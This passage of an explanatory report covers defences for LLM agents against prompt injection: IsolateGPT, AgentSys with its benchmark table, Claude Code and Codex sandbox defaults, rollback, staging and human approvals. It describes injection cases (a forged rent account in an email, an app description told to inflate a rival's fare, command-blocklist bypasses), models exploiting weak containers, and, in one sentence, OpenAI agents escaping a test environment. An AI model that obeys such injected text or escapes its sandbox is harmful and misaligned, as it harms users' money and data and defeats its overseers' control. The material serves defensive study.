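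In one of their examples, a user compares fares from two ride-sharing apps, and one app's description contains an instruction to inflate the other's fare. The attack works when both descriptions are in the same context. In IsolateGPT, the dishonest app's instructions never reach the model that handles its competitor. In the rent payment example, a hostile email could mislead the mail app's model, but that model would have to send a request to the hub before the bank app did anything. The attack would still succeed if the user approved a request containing the wrong account.

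Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT worked as well as a version without isolation on test requests from the LangChain framework, and added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of them. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) later tested IsolateGPT on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, in *AgentSys*. They found that no attacks succeeded, but that it completed only 6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 64% for an undefended agent. They attribute the low completion rate to its rigid execution paths. Ning Zhang is an author of both papers, so the poor result is unlikely to come from a rival group reconstructing IsolateGPT carelessly.

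### How AgentSys restricts results

Wen and colleagues' own system, from February 2026, separates individual tool results instead of apps. The main agent never reads raw results. For the rent payment, it would work roughly like this:

1. The main agent calls the mail search and declares what it wants back, here one field called `amount` that contains a number.
2. The software runs the search and gives the email to a new worker agent. The worker also receives the requested format and a record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the conversation.
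3. The worker returns `{"amount": 1200}`, and the software discards the worker's context.
4. The main agent reads that result and decides what to do next.

The main agent can therefore change course after each result, unlike an agent with a fixed plan. A worker can also call tools, for example to open an attachment, and each call creates another worker. If a worker's call could have side effects, a separate validator model first checks it against the user's request. If the validator rejects the call, another model strips the email of anything that resembles an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a limited number of times.

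The table shows the results on AgentDojo, averaged over its four settings.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, AgentSys | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 64.4% | 30.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 76.7% | 51.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8% | 74.9% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3% | 84.1% | 7.8% | 1.2% |
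| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5% | 72.7% | 36.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 26.4% | 14.1% | 3.5% |

AgentSys slightly improves task completion, as its abstract says, but only for the two GPT-4o models. With GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, task completion fell by ten percentage points and attack success fell by 3.5 points. That may still be worthwhile for an agent with access to a bank account, but it is a much worse result than the one for GPT-4o-mini suggests.

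The baseline for the GPT-4o models also seems to come from an older version of AgentDojo, because their attack rates on office tasks match totals of 240 cases without the defence and 560 with it. The reduction is also large in the other three settings, so this mismatch doesn't change the overall result.

Separating the contexts reduced attacks more than the validator and cleaning step combined. With GPT-4o-mini, isolation alone cut attack success to 2.2%, though task completion fell to 56%. The validator and cleaning step without isolation left attack success at 8.6%. Isolation probably helps more because hostile text in an ordinary agent's context can influence every later step. On undefended four-step tasks, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the agent first read the hostile text at step 1, and 15% when it first read it at step 2. These were different tasks, however, so timing may not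 account for the whole difference.

AgentSys used 3.25 million tokens on the benchmark, about four times as many as the undefended agent. Progent used 2.60 million and CaMeL 6.09 million.

### What still gets through

A restricted result can still be false, just as a value in CaMeL's fixed program can. If the main agent asks for an account number, the worker returns the forged one. The validator doesn't check the main agent's own calls, so it wouldn't examine the resulting transfer.

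A text field can also contain instructions. If the main agent asks for the landlord's latest news as text, the worker may return an instruction to pay a deposit to a new account.

The restriction is also looser than the paper's term "schema-validated" suggests. The main agent accepts any result that is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. The software doesn't check whether the fields and types match the request, so a worker could return an unrequested field. Wen and colleagues tried an attack that told the worker to do this, and it raised average attack success only from 0.8% to 1.4%. An attack that a model refined over several attempts averaged 2.1%, with 6.9% in the banking setting and below 1% in the others. Rejecting unrequested fields would be a simple improvement, but it wouldn't catch a false value in a requested field.

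### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI give their coding agents different sandbox defaults. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. Once the user turns it on, shell commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain credentials, unless the user blocks access. The list of permitted network domains starts empty, and in the normal interactive mode Claude Code asks before a command contacts a new one.

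The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If the rent agent's bank connection were a local MCP server, the sandbox wouldn't restrict it. To sandbox these servers too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

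If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In the default permission mode, Claude Code asks the user first, unless the user has already created a rule allowing that command. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Users and administrators can turn off both behaviours.

Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, commands on the user's computer have no network access and can write only to the current workspace, which includes temporary folders. Codex asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. In the cloud version, setup scripts can use secrets while installing software, but the system removes the secrets before the agent starts.

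Codex can also request approval for calls to connected apps that are labelled as having side effects, and it always does so when a tool is labelled destructive. For the rent payment, this matters more than the file and network limits because it can apply to the transfer itself. But the labels come from the tool's own description, so a badly labelled transfer tool might not trigger an approval request.

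Companies can set stricter limits than these defaults. OpenAI's own network policy, described in *Running Codex safely*, allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users who must not share data.

### Defences that researchers rarely test together

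It is hard to tell from the published research whether a developer should spend more effort on a sandbox or an authorizer. In July 2026, Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on containing coding agents and sorted them into 17 categories. Five papers propose or evaluate isolation systems, and six propose access control. None of the 11 compares its system with one from the other group on a shared benchmark, so they don't show which works better against the same attack or how much a developer gains by using both.

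Wen and colleagues, whose paper isn't in the review, partly fill this gap by running IsolateGPT, Progent, CaMeL and AgentSys on the same AgentDojo tasks. But AgentDojo's attacks misuse the agent's tools and never try to escape from a sandbox, so the comparison covers separate contexts but not containers or virtual machines.

Race conditions get little attention in either group. The review has two papers on state that changes between a check and an action, and four on attacks through MCP tools. A tool that changes after the user approves it poses a similar problem, because the software relies on an outdated check. Rashidi found no citations between the two sets of papers and suggests that checking again just before use might help with both problems. Isolation alone wouldn't have stopped the earlier attack on the bank's payee record.

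Tests of defences against realistic bypasses are also rare. ShellSieve, one of the reviewed systems, used a model to find ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. A shell usually offers many ways to do the same forbidden thing, which is a good reason to prefer a short list of permitted actions. None of the isolation or access-control papers in the review tests its own defence against these bypasses.

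Sandboxes can fail. SandboxEscapeBench gave leading models containers with known kinds of weakness, and the models found and exploited some of the weaknesses. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, researchers demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and the coding agent Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that manipulated the model without crossing a security boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment in which the company was testing them, with no outside hijacker involved.

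Rashidi infers these gaps mostly from a lack of citations and shared tests in a limited selection of papers. The review omits AgentSys and may have missed other relevant work.

### Undoing and delaying actions

If a hijacked step gets past the other defences, undoing it can still limit the damage. A sandbox can save a snapshot before each risky step and restore it afterwards. DeltaBox, one of the systems in Rashidi's review, saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, so saving and restoring take only a few milliseconds. Another system groups actions into units that either finish completely or are rolled back. Its designer reports that every rollback succeeded in his own evaluation. For coding, ordinary version control does much of this, and OpenAI advises Codex users to commit their work often so that they can reverse small changes.

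A snapshot covers only what is inside the sandbox. Restoring the rent agent's files doesn't recover money it has already sent to a stranger's account. The restored agent may also pay again, as it might after resuming from an old checkpoint.

Several actions in the rent example are hard or impossible to reverse. A bank may be able to recall a transfer, but only if the money is still in the recipient's account and the other bank cooperates. Confirmed cryptocurrency payments have no recall process. Once a recipient has read a bank statement, the disclosure can't be undone. A user can replace a leaked password but can't undo what a thief did with it in the meantime.

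Staging makes some of these actions reversible for a while. The agent prepares the action, and the software carries it out after a check or a waiting period. YoloFS does this for files by holding an agent's changes separately until someone accepts them. A bank could hold the rent transfer for a day and notify the user, who could cancel it if the account was wrong. A waiting period works well for rent but badly for anything urgent, and it doesn't help if nobody looks at the notification.

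### How well people review approvals

Human approval comes before the action, so it can prevent harm that no rollback would repair, but its effectiveness depends on what the person can check. A user asked to approve "pay the rent" can't see from the request that the account is forged. A request to pay account 9902 is better, but few people remember their landlord's account number. The software should show the proposed number beside the saved one and point out any difference.

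There is little evidence on how reliably people catch harmful requests, and none of Rashidi's 17 categories measures it. One paper in the review, by Peiran Wang and two colleagues, examined dozens of academic papers and deployed systems and found that research rarely studies the approval methods companies actually use. It concludes that those methods leave users with either approval fatigue or uncontrolled autonomy. The YoloFS paper, which draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes a similar choice in which users often had to give the agent unrestricted access or approve its actions constantly. Both findings suggest that the problem is common, but neither gives an error rate.

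If an agent sends the user 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the user sees a harmful one about every 20 days, among nearly a thousand harmless ones. By then, most people probably no longer read each request carefully. An agent that asked only about payments might ask once a month.

Vendors are already trying to send users fewer approval requests. Claude Code's sandbox can approve commands automatically because the operating system limits what they can reach. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewing model instead of the user. The reviewer checks for signs of data theft, destructive actions and similar risks, and the action doesn't run if the review fails or times out. A model isn't subject to fatigue, but it can make the same mistake as the agent if both rely on the forged email.

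Approvals can also last longer than the user intended. When Claude Code prompts for approval of a new network domain, the user can choose not to be asked again. Commands in every later session in that project can then contact the domain without another prompt.
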